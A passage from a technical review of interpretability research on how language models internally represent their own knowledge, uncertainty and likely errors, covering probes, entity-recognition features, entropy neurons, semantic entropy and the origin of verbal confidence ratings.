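They first labelled an answer correct if it shared enough keywords with the true conclusion. With these labels, ten text features predicted correctness on new problems with an AUROC of 0.870, and the probes reached 0.856. They then had two leading language models judge the answers, and the judges agreed on at least 99% of them. Under a strict standard, the share of correct answers fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the text features then had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Under a more lenient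 standard, the scores were 0.970 and 0.837. Adding the activations to the text features did not improve the predictions. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-conclusions, which are visible in the text.

Keyword labels also distort the comparison because they depend partly on how an answer is worded. A probe that detects wording will therefore appear to detect correctness, even on new problems. Seo and colleagues describe a similar fault in factual datasets. One dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so the equally good answer "mathematics" counts as an error. A probe can learn which kinds of question have incomplete answer lists and so appear to detect when the model is wrong.

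The activations may still be informative, but if the errors can already be identified from the text, the experiment cannot show whether the activations contain anything more.

### Verifying a conclusion with one word

The researchers therefore designed a task in which the wording of the answer could reveal nothing. The model received premises and a proposed conclusion, and answered YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others had a single edit that made it invalid.

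Qwen3 0.6B output YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. Using the overlap in wording between premises and conclusion instead gave an AUROC of 0.759, and using a separate text encoder gave 0.642.

The probe succeeded partly because some conclusions sounded implausible on their own. With the premises removed, a probe still scored 0.817. But when the edit kept the same words and only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the score was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so in those cases the model must have related the conclusion to the premises.

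Most of this information was also available at the model's output. The margin, which is the raw score for YES minus the raw score for NO, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. The model always said YES because every margin was positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Subtracting a single constant, chosen using other logical structures, from every margin raised accuracy to 81.0%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly because it moved the average margin to about zero.

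| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy after correcting the margin | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin (AUROC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe (AUROC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's largely because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as model size increased. On the 82 problems that the 4B model got wrong, the probe was correct 63.4% of the time.

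A second task asked whether an ant would end up at a given position after a series of moves on a grid. The false positions were the true endpoints of other routes, so the position alone didn't reveal the answer. On routes of two or three moves, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin 0.587. On routes of four to six moves, which the model could barely follow, the scores were 0.581 and 0.538. The probe therefore finds only a weak signal where the model has computed little.

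These experiments give good evidence that probes can recover information the text does not reveal. But whether a conclusion follows depends only on the logic problem, so the answer is the same for every model. A model could represent this perfectly without representing anything about its own ability. To predict an error, a probe also needs information about what the model will answer.

### Does the probe work out the answer itself?

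In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, additions such as 327 + 471 and read its activations at the equals sign, just before it answered. They chose 800 additions so that the model got half of them right. One set of probes predicted the first digit the model would write, and another predicted the first digit of the true sum.

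Both sets reached more than 90% accuracy in the last layers. Because the model arranges digits roughly in a circle, one successful design projected the activation onto a plane and read the digit from its angle. Comparing the two predicted digits gives an error detector, since a disagreement suggests the model is about to make a mistake. Most of the detectors tested were more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

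But the probe for the true sum might have learned to add the two numbers itself, if the activation still contains them, rather than read the model's work. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5 of 26, where small neural networks recovered each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have predicted the sum accurately there too, but they did so only in much deeper layers. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers hold partial, noisy information about the right result, which the probe refines, and not necessarily a clean copy of the answer.

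That conclusion is reasonable, but the test doesn't rule out another explanation. The probes trained on only 560 additions, which may be too few to learn addition from the numbers as layer 5 represents them. A later layer could represent the same numbers in a form that is easier for a probe to add.

The error detectors were also near chance in the early layers, although the numbers that make a sum hard were already readable there. This is some evidence against the idea that the detectors only recognise hard sums. Without retraining, they were about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems that needed only addition. In a self-correction trial, the best detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. Asking the model to redo them fixed at most 11.8% of the wrong steps, and most versions of the request left all the right ones unchanged.

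This signal concerns the particular model, since it depends on which digit that model is about to write. But it appears only at that point, so it is closer to detecting a slip than to predicting which problems the model can solve.

### Questions on which models differ

Comparing models separates ability from difficulty more directly. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own success and each other's on MMLU. When the predictor saw only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness.

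This comparison is weaker than it looks. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate. The test also covered all the questions, which can hide a difference between models, as the worked example shows. When the predictor could also see the answer, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

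Ashuach and colleagues isolated the questions on which models differ, and found the small advantage for a model's own activations on factual questions described earlier. The advantage appeared only from about layers 10 to 15, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving facts. In a follow-up that added the larger Qwen3 32B, the three original models' own activations were still ahead on all three factual datasets, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers. Seven of the nine differences were statistically significant.

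However, the absolute scores were low. The reported differences imply that probes on a model's own activations scored about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, compared with roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on all questions. As in the worked example, most of the original score came from question difficulty that the models share.

Part of the advantage may also come from a lower score for the probe on the other model's activations. A probe that predicts A's success from B's activations will partly learn to detect B's success, because the two models usually succeed or fail on the same questions. On questions where only one model succeeds, detecting B's success ranks them backwards. Some of the probes on other models' activations did score slightly below 0.5. But this effect would require B's activations to contain information about B's own success, so the gap is still evidence that at least one of the models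 has a signal specific to itself.

There was no such gap for mathematics. On MATH, where each pair of models differed on 2,500 to 3,000 questions, the advantage stayed near zero at every depth. On GSM1K, the other model's activations usually did better, although each pair differed on only 142 to 216 questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes predict mathematical failures better than students' ratings do. This is compatible with the results above, because problems may be hard for language models in general without being hard for students.

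Kadavath and colleagues trained each of two differently pretrained models, A and B, to predict both models' success, and the results were mixed. Model B predicted B's success better than model A did, with AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.846, but the two models predicted A's success equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863.

### Before and after a model learns new facts

Another way to hold difficulty constant is to ask different models the same questions. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe that uses a model's activations at the name of a person, place or thing to predict the share of questions about it that the model would answer correctly. Across six models, the predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. The number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a measure of its popularity, correlated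 with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32.

Gottesman and Geva then trained Llama 2 7B separately on Wikipedia passages about each of 20 subjects. The share of correct answers about the chosen subject rose by 0.16 on average. The probe's score rose by 0.18, even though they had fitted the probe before this training. If the probe tracked only the subject's difficulty or popularity, its score should not have changed. Scores for other subjects stayed roughly constant, so the rise was not a general drift. The probe may still be responding to the model's familiarity with the name rather than to the new facts. Training on passages that mention the subject but don't answer the questions would help distinguish these two explanations.

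The probe missed a change in the opposite direction, when learning about one subject made the model worse at questions about others. For 85 of these, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the probe's score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. The knowledge seems to have remained in the model. Accuracy returned almost to its original level when the researchers copied the activations for the subject's name from a middle layer to a point near the end of the network, skipping the layers between.

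After these controls, there is therefore still a modest signal on factual questions that is specific to the model. It may track what the model has stored, which the model sometimes fails to use when it answers.

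## What inside a model marks an answer as unknown or uncertain?

Probes show that a model's activations carry some information about its own factual knowledge, but not what produces that information or how the model uses it. Researchers have found features that respond to unfamiliar names and can make a model decline to answer. They have also found neurons that lower its confidence in the next token, and directions in its activations that predict how much its answers would vary in meaning. These signals can conflict, since a model may recognise a name without having the requested fact, or be uncertain about the wording of an answer but not its content.

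### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, $a_j$ is its strength in this activation, and $b$ is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero. Researchers call the directions features, and many correspond to something recognisable in the text.

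Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to look for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of unknown names and of known ones. The difference between these rates is the feature's separation score, so a feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so that a feature that worked only for films could not rank first.

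In the smaller model, the scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The best "known" feature was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The best "unknown" feature was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown, on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". For 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" features less often.

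The researchers then steered the chat version of the smaller model while it processed 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model declined to answer some of them. Adding the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of name, and adding the "known" feature lowered them slightly. When asked about Wilson Brown, the model declined to answer without steering but invented an answer with the "known" feature added. With the "unknown" feature added, it declined to answer a question about a famous player.

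The rise to almost 100% overstates the feature's normal influence, because the added direction was about twice as large as the whole residual stream at that point. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction when it declines to answer. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

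The features came from an autoencoder trained on the base model, so the model distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names before anyone trained it to act as an assistant or decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training then connected this signal to refusal.

The signal also seems to affect whether the model looks up a fact. When a model recalls a fact about a person, attention heads in later layers copy it from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature to a known name reduced this attention, and adding the "known" feature increased it. The features may therefore help control retrieval, and are not necessarily an assessment of whether it will succeed.

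Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew each name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature to known names weakened the preference for "yes", so the feature has some influence on what the model reports about its own knowledge as well as on whether it declines to answer.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the particular fact asked about, so the researchers searched separately for features that predict errors when the model does answer. In Gemma 2B, the best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732 before the model had written anything. But in ordinary text, this feature was most active on statements about missing information, such as a report that a fire's cause was still under investigation. It may represent the general idea that something is unknown, no matter to whom, which the model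 then applies to its own case.

Most of this evidence is in English. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extended the test to other languages, including Arabic, and found shared entity features across layers 4 to 10. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet steering the features still worked. This suggests the features track whether the model has an answer about something familiar, not whether the answer is true.

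### A refusal that is on by default

The evidence suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, declines by default unless something signals that a name is known, rather than answering unless something signals that the name is unknown. Researchers traced this default refusal with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token.

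Haiku has no facts about anyone named Michael Batkin. If it is continuing a text that reads "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it fills in pickleball. Training on text encourages this, since a sport is the likely continuation. When a user asks Haiku the same question in a conversation, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of such an athlete.

In the conversation, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards an apology. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user activate the "can't answer" group. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that group's activation, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

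For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate more general features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

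This arrangement suggests how a model can hallucinate, or state something false or unsupported as fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. The known-answer features were inactive for Batson but weakly active for Karpathy. Suppressing them in the Karpathy case strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model decline.

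So the model recognised the person, and this turned off its refusal as if it could also recall the paper. It then gave a plausible guess, a famous paper from the right field. If this explanation holds generally, hallucinations should be especially common when a question is about a well-known person but the model lacks the requested detail.

The graphs leave out part of the mechanism. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on a question about Michael Jordan was not enough to make Haiku decline, but the equivalent change made Gemma decline a question about a famous basketball player in at least one example. The difference could come from the models or from the strength of the steering. In Haiku, too, most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. The account also rests on a few prompts, so it shows how some hallucinations arise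 but not how many arise this way.

### Lowering confidence in the next token

A model also has to decide how much probability to put on each possible next token. It first gives each token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits matter, and shrinking all the logits by the same factor makes the probabilities more even. Suppose that there are only three tokens:

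| Token | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| B | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

The top probability falls from 87% to 67%, but the ranking stays the same. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Here it rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats.

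Models contain neurons that do almost exactly this. Just before it computes the logits, a model normalises the final activation, rescaling it to a standard size. Anything that makes the activation larger therefore makes the rest of it smaller after rescaling. The matrix that converts activations to logits also nearly ignores some directions. A neuron that writes in those directions has little direct effect on any logit, but it still makes the activation larger. Suppose that the activation has length 10 and the neuron adds a component of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The new length is

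$$\sqrt{10^2 + 17.3^2} \approx 20$$

Normalisation now divides by twice as much, which halves the logits.

Earlier researchers found neurons in GPT-2 that had large weights but little direct effect on the logits, and called them entropy neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how they work. In GPT-2 Small, each activation has 768 numbers, and the matrix that converts the final activation into logits nearly ignores about a dozen directions. The entropy neurons' output lies almost entirely in those directions.

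To confirm that the effect passes through normalisation, the researchers set one neuron at a time to its average value and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, then repeated this with the normalisation scale held fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B.

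These neurons seem to protect the model against large penalties for confident errors. During training, the penalty at each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example above, halving the logits raises the penalty from 0.14 to 0.41 if A comes next, but lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if C does. The neuron therefore increases the penalty a little when the model is right and reduces it much more when the model is badly wrong. In one passage, GPT-2 Small incorrectly gave a high probability to "Mes" continuing as "Mesotherapy", and the strongest of these neurons became active and reduced the penalty.

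Stolfo and colleagues also studied repeated text, where a model can predict the next token very confidently by copying. They presented 100-token passages, each twice in a row. When they stopped that same neuron from exceeding its earlier average during the second copy, entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition made the neuron much less active. At least in this case, the neuron responds to a sign that the model is copying, which doesn't require assessing whether the prediction is right.

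*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up this connection by investigating whether entropy neurons help regulate how much a model copies from its context when the context conflicts with what the model has learned. Another follow-up, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), found sparse-autoencoder features in the same nearly ignored directions. Removing one of them had an unusually large effect on entropy, apparently through normalisation, but removing some others had almost none. The mechanism can therefore be found with a different method, but not every feature that writes in these directions is important for confidence.

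Stolfo and colleagues identified a second way to adjust confidence, in which neurons in Pythia and GPT-2 move the prediction towards or away from the general frequency of tokens in the training text. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to resemble these frequencies. In one Pythia model, a neuron moved predictions towards these frequencies by suppressing common tokens, because the model was already predicting them too often.

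All these neurons regulate confidence in the next token, which is a poor measure of confidence in an answer. For example, a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's" because either could begin the same correct answer.

### Uncertainty over meanings

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed this problem by measuring variation in what answers mean. They sampled several answers to a question and grouped those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which another language model can judge. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

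$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_C p(C)\,\ln p(C)$$

In the simplest version, $p(C)$ is the share of the samples that fall in group $C$. Suppose that seven of ten answers mean one thing and three mean another:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.61 \text{ nats}$$

If ten answers all agreed in meaning, their semantic entropy would be zero, however they were worded. Counting ten different wordings as separate answers would give an entropy of $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, whether or not the answers agreed.

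Semantic entropy targets what the researchers call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that another sample may give a different answer. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a similar wrong one. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for P(True), the model's own probability that its answer is true.

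Semantic entropy can be low for wrong answers and high for correct ones. It is zero if a model always gives Sydney as Australia's capital, and high if a model asked to name a French river correctly names a different one each time. Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. When asked when a digital television service launched, a model gave the full date in some samples and only the year in others, and the method counted these as disagreement.

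Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, and it measures uncertainty only from the model's outputs. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a linear probe could predict semantic entropy from the model's activations in a single run. The researchers computed semantic entropy from ten samples for each training question, labelled it high or low, and trained the probe to predict the label. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the labels come entirely from the model's sampled answers.

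On short answers from four models, the probes separated high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs from 0.7 to 0.95 when they used activations from the end of the answer. They did only slightly worse with activations from the end of the question. So the model's activations already carry information about how much its answers would vary before it writes anything.

Some of that information describes the question. For Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the scores were very high even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because many of the questions ask for a yes or no, so the answers can't vary much. A probe could do well on BioASQ by recognising the type of question.

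A further experiment makes it less likely that the probe relies only on such cues. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions together with passages that made the answers easy to work out. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated chance of high entropy, which had clustered around 90%, also fell, although the probe had not been trained on questions with added passages. This shows that the signal responds to available information, but the signal may not be specific to this model, because the passages would have made the questions easier for any model.

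Kossen and colleagues also used the semantic entropy probes to predict errors and compared them with probes trained on correctness. The two kinds of probe did about equally well on tasks seen in training. On unseen tasks, the semantic entropy probes' AUROC was 0.022 to 0.105 higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They did not match the method of sampling ten answers, which takes more compute.

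One explanation for this advantage is that variation in a model's answers is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world and on how accurate the labels are. Another is that correctness probes learn which topics in their training questions are hard, which doesn't help on new tasks. Either way, the result suggests that probes partly detect the model's tendency to give inconsistent answers.

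Han, Kossen and colleagues, in *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, found that a very small set of neurons predicted semantic entropy as well as all the neurons together. They identified this set by training probes with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Changing those neurons altered the semantic uncertainty of the model's answers, though they may not be what normally determines it.

### One signal or several?

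Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, argue that models have several internal measures of uncertainty, rather than a single one reflected in unfamiliar names, varied answers and likely errors. They trained linear probes to predict whether answers were correct on 16 sets of questions covering facts, common sense, science, mathematics and code. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' accuracy at the best layer ranged from 58% on GSM8K word problems to 76% on factual questions, compared with about 50% for guessing.

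The directions were mostly close to perpendicular, and a probe trained on one set often did little better than chance on another. Probes transferred better within a subject. In Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained on any of three sets of math word problems helped to predict correctness on the other two.

Neither observation proves that the model has separate signals. Researchers estimate each direction from limited data, and two noisy estimates of the same direction can be almost perpendicular. If each estimate consists of a shared part of length 1 and an independent random part of length 3, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1 (it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). The noise may hardly affect accuracy if the activations vary little in the directions of the noise.

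The failed transfer is stronger evidence, but accuracy depends on the threshold the probe uses to separate right answers from wrong ones. A probe might still rank answers well on a new task but have its threshold in the wrong place. Kadavath and colleagues and Paganelli and colleagues both found that rankings transfer better than probabilities do. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would distinguish a misplaced threshold from a signal that is specific to one task.

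Cohen and colleagues also report that larger models don't have clearer uncertainty signals, but that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthens the signals. Their results support the claim about size over the modest range they tested. Accuracy at the best layer, averaged over the 16 sets, is 67% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 69% for one with 8 billion. The evidence that instruction tuning helps is less consistent, since with tuning the same average rises from 69% to 73% for Llama 3.1 8B but stays at 72% for Qwen3 14B.

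In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied whether models compute uncertainty separately from answers. They trained probes to predict the share of 32 sampled answers that would be right, which Kadavath and colleagues called P(IK). They then blanked out the name in a question, so the model could no longer answer correctly, and restored one activation at a time from a run on the intact question. If the same parts of the network produce both the answer and the uncertainty, the probability of the right answer and the probe's confidence should recover together. A restoration that brings the first halfway back should do the same for the second.

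Across eight models and five sets of questions, mostly about facts, restoring or disabling parts of the network had largely the same effect on accuracy as on the probe's output. For a question about the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, a Malaysian politician, almost the same activations restored both. Teplica and colleagues conclude that, for factual recall, confidence comes mainly from the process that produces the answer. That would make it closer to first-order confidence than to a separate check on the answer.

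One exception was the question of who owns Google Street View. Restoring the activations at the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the right answer, which is also "Google". The same often happened with other questions that contained their answer. The restoration test also left out questions on which the model was confidently wrong, because it then has no right answer to restore. A separate check would be most useful in those cases, so the experiment provides the least evidence about the cases that best distinguish the two accounts.

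### Uncertainty while the model reasons

A model's uncertainty about its final answer changes as it writes out its reasoning. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) tracked the probabilities of different final answers as GPT-3.5 wrote each token. Sometimes a single token moved the model from low to high confidence in an answer. A measurement taken only at the end would miss this, because the model may look certain of an answer that depended on one arbitrary word choice.

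*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) asked whether a model's activations represent the answers it could still reach at each point in its reasoning. Zur and colleagues estimated the distribution of final answers during the reasoning, trained linear probes to predict it, and steered the model towards different answers. They found that steering worked best when the model was still uncertain, and that activations could predict the distribution of its final answers.

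The steering result has a simple explanation that doesn't require the model to represent alternatives. A push of a given size changes an answer's probability more when two answers are equally likely than when one is strongly favored. Lowering an answer's logit by 1 relative to the other reduces its probability from 50% to 27%, but only from 98% to 95%. The successful prediction from activations is better evidence, though the reasoning written so far also gives clues about which answers remain likely. Comparing it with a predictor that reads only that text would show how much the activations add.

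### When the model answers anyway

A model can also contain a clear signal that it should not answer and still answer. An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct used 3,369 questions, about a third of which had no definite answer because they were subjective, hypothetical or about the future, for example. At layer 15 of 32, a linear probe reading the end of the question separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy. This is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so the larger group doesn't dominate the result. But the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions:

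| Questions | Model answered | Model abstained | Share abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1,696 | 641 | 27.4% |
| Unanswerable | 780 | 252 | 24.4% |

The model abstained slightly more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Reluctance to abstain doesn't fully explain this, because a reluctant model would normally still abstain more often on unanswerable questions. A separate probe for correct abstention reached only 74.1%. Among the unanswerable questions, those the model answered lay, on average, further towards the unanswerable side of the direction than those it declined.

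The size of the gap is uncertain because both measurements have weaknesses. The answerable questions came from trivia and general-knowledge datasets, while the unanswerable ones came from a different source and differed in type. The probe may have responded to that difference, and the experiment did not compare it with a predictor based on the questions' text. A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and people checked only 15 of its classifications. Some answers to the unanswerable questions may also have been reasonable, since a model can discuss a subjective question without inventing facts.

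An unanswerable question is also different from one whose answer this model doesn't know. Nobody can say for certain what will happen in the future, so a probe can detect questions about the future without any information about what Llama knows. The experiment therefore shows a gap between recognising a type of question and acting on it, which is a weaker finding than a gap between self-knowledge and behaviour.

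One possible cause is that chat training rewards helpful-looking answers more than admissions of ignorance. Another is that the direction represents something related to answerability, such as how factual a question sounds, that the model doesn't use to decide whether to abstain. Steering could help separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include it. The Gemma 2 chat model answered many questions about unfamiliar names until researchers strengthened its "unknown" feature. A signal that can cause refusal may therefore be too weak to do so in normal use, but the Llama experiment does not show that its answerability direction can cause refusal at all.

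## When a model states its confidence, where does the number come from?

Many users of commercial models can't see activations or token probabilities, so they can only find out how confident a model is in an answer by asking it. The model will reply with a percentage or a phrase such as "highly likely". That reply could come from an internal signal like those described above, or it could just be the kind of reply that usually follows such a question in the training text.

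In the verbal-confidence study, Kumaran and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B produces its confidence rating, comparing two hypotheses. The model might compute its confidence only when the prompt asks for a rating, by looking back over the question and answer. Or it might compute its confidence while processing the answer, store the result and retrieve it when asked.

The prompt contained a trivia question and Gemma's earlier answer, followed by a newline. Next came instructions to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%), and the prompt ended with "Confidence:". The model produces its rating at that final colon. The activation at the newline can't depend on the instructions, because they come later. If that activation carries a confidence signal that affects the rating, the model must have computed the signal before it processed the instructions.

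Gemma's confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71 and had a calibration error of 0.12, so they were informative enough to be worth tracing.

The experiments can show that Gemma computes confidence before anyone asks for a rating, but not that it does so whenever it answers a question. The researchers pasted the answer into the prompt instead of having Gemma write it there. This makes no difference to the activations if all the earlier text is the same, but the rating prompt opens by telling Gemma that it will see a question and an answer it gave before, which might itself prompt an evaluation.

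### From the answer to the rating

Kumaran and colleagues built a steering direction by averaging the activations for 25 answers that Gemma rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average for 25 that it rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the newline, which served as a control.

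In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that the model no longer had information about what the answer was. Ratings that had been high fell to the lowest level. Restoring only the newline's original activation at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% at the control token. Restoring the final colon's activation in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the model converts that activation directly into the rating.

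Replacing the activation at the newline with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases (mean ablation) partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25. So the model normally relies on that activation to some extent.

The newline might only store the content of the answer, which the model could evaluate later. The swaps between high- and low-confidence cases described earlier count against this. They moved the rating towards the confidence of the case that supplied the activation, most strongly at layer 26, and wrong content alone can't explain why the rating moved in that direction.

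Finally, the researchers blocked attention between particular positions, so that information could no longer pass from one token to another. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and counted how often the digit changed.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Newline to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
| Final colon to newline | about 21% | 30–36 |
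| Final colon to question and answer | about 10% | no clear peak |
| Final colon to control token | about 10% | no clear peak |

The order of the layers suggests that information moves from the answer to the newline, and then from the newline to the final colon. Cutting the final colon off from the question and answer had no more effect than the control, which counts against the just-in-time hypothesis.

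That last result is weaker evidence than the positive ones, because information can travel by other routes. In the original long prompt, blocking the final colon's attention to the newline also had no effect, probably because the more than a hundred instruction tokens between them can pass the signal on. When the researchers stopped every later token from attending to the newline, 20% of ratings changed. Stopping every later token from attending to the last token of the answer changed 50% of ratings, but only 20% if the newline could still attend to it. Much of the information the rating needs can therefore pass through the newline alone.

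Interventions like these can also change a rating just by disrupting the model. Kumaran and colleagues report that their changes stayed within the normal range of activations, but by their own measurements the stronger steering went slightly outside it. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, because an equally large change at the control token had no effect.

### More than token probabilities

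To test the first-order account, the researchers summarised the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways, including their average, minimum and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, the six summaries explained only 10.0% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. The newline's activation at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

The model's confidence ratings mostly reflect something other than log-probabilities, even though log-probabilities predicted correctness slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75. Intervening at the colon just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token, had no effect on the rating. Both results favour a second-order account, in which the model evaluates how well the finished answer fits the question.

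These results don't rule out a richer first-order account. The computation that chooses an answer also assigns probabilities to the alternatives, but the probabilities of the chosen tokens don't show whether the runner-up was a different answer or the same answer in different words. If the model's confidence used that information, the effect would appear in this analysis as variance that log-probabilities can't explain. The 38% figure also comes from a layer after those where the model seems to retrieve the signal at the final colon, so the rating may not use everything the probe found there.

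This is compatible with Teplica and colleagues' conclusion that confidence comes mainly from the process that produces the answer. Both findings can hold because their probe estimated success from the question, whereas Gemma gives its rating after finishing the answer. A model could have a first-order estimate before it answers and make a separate evaluation afterwards.

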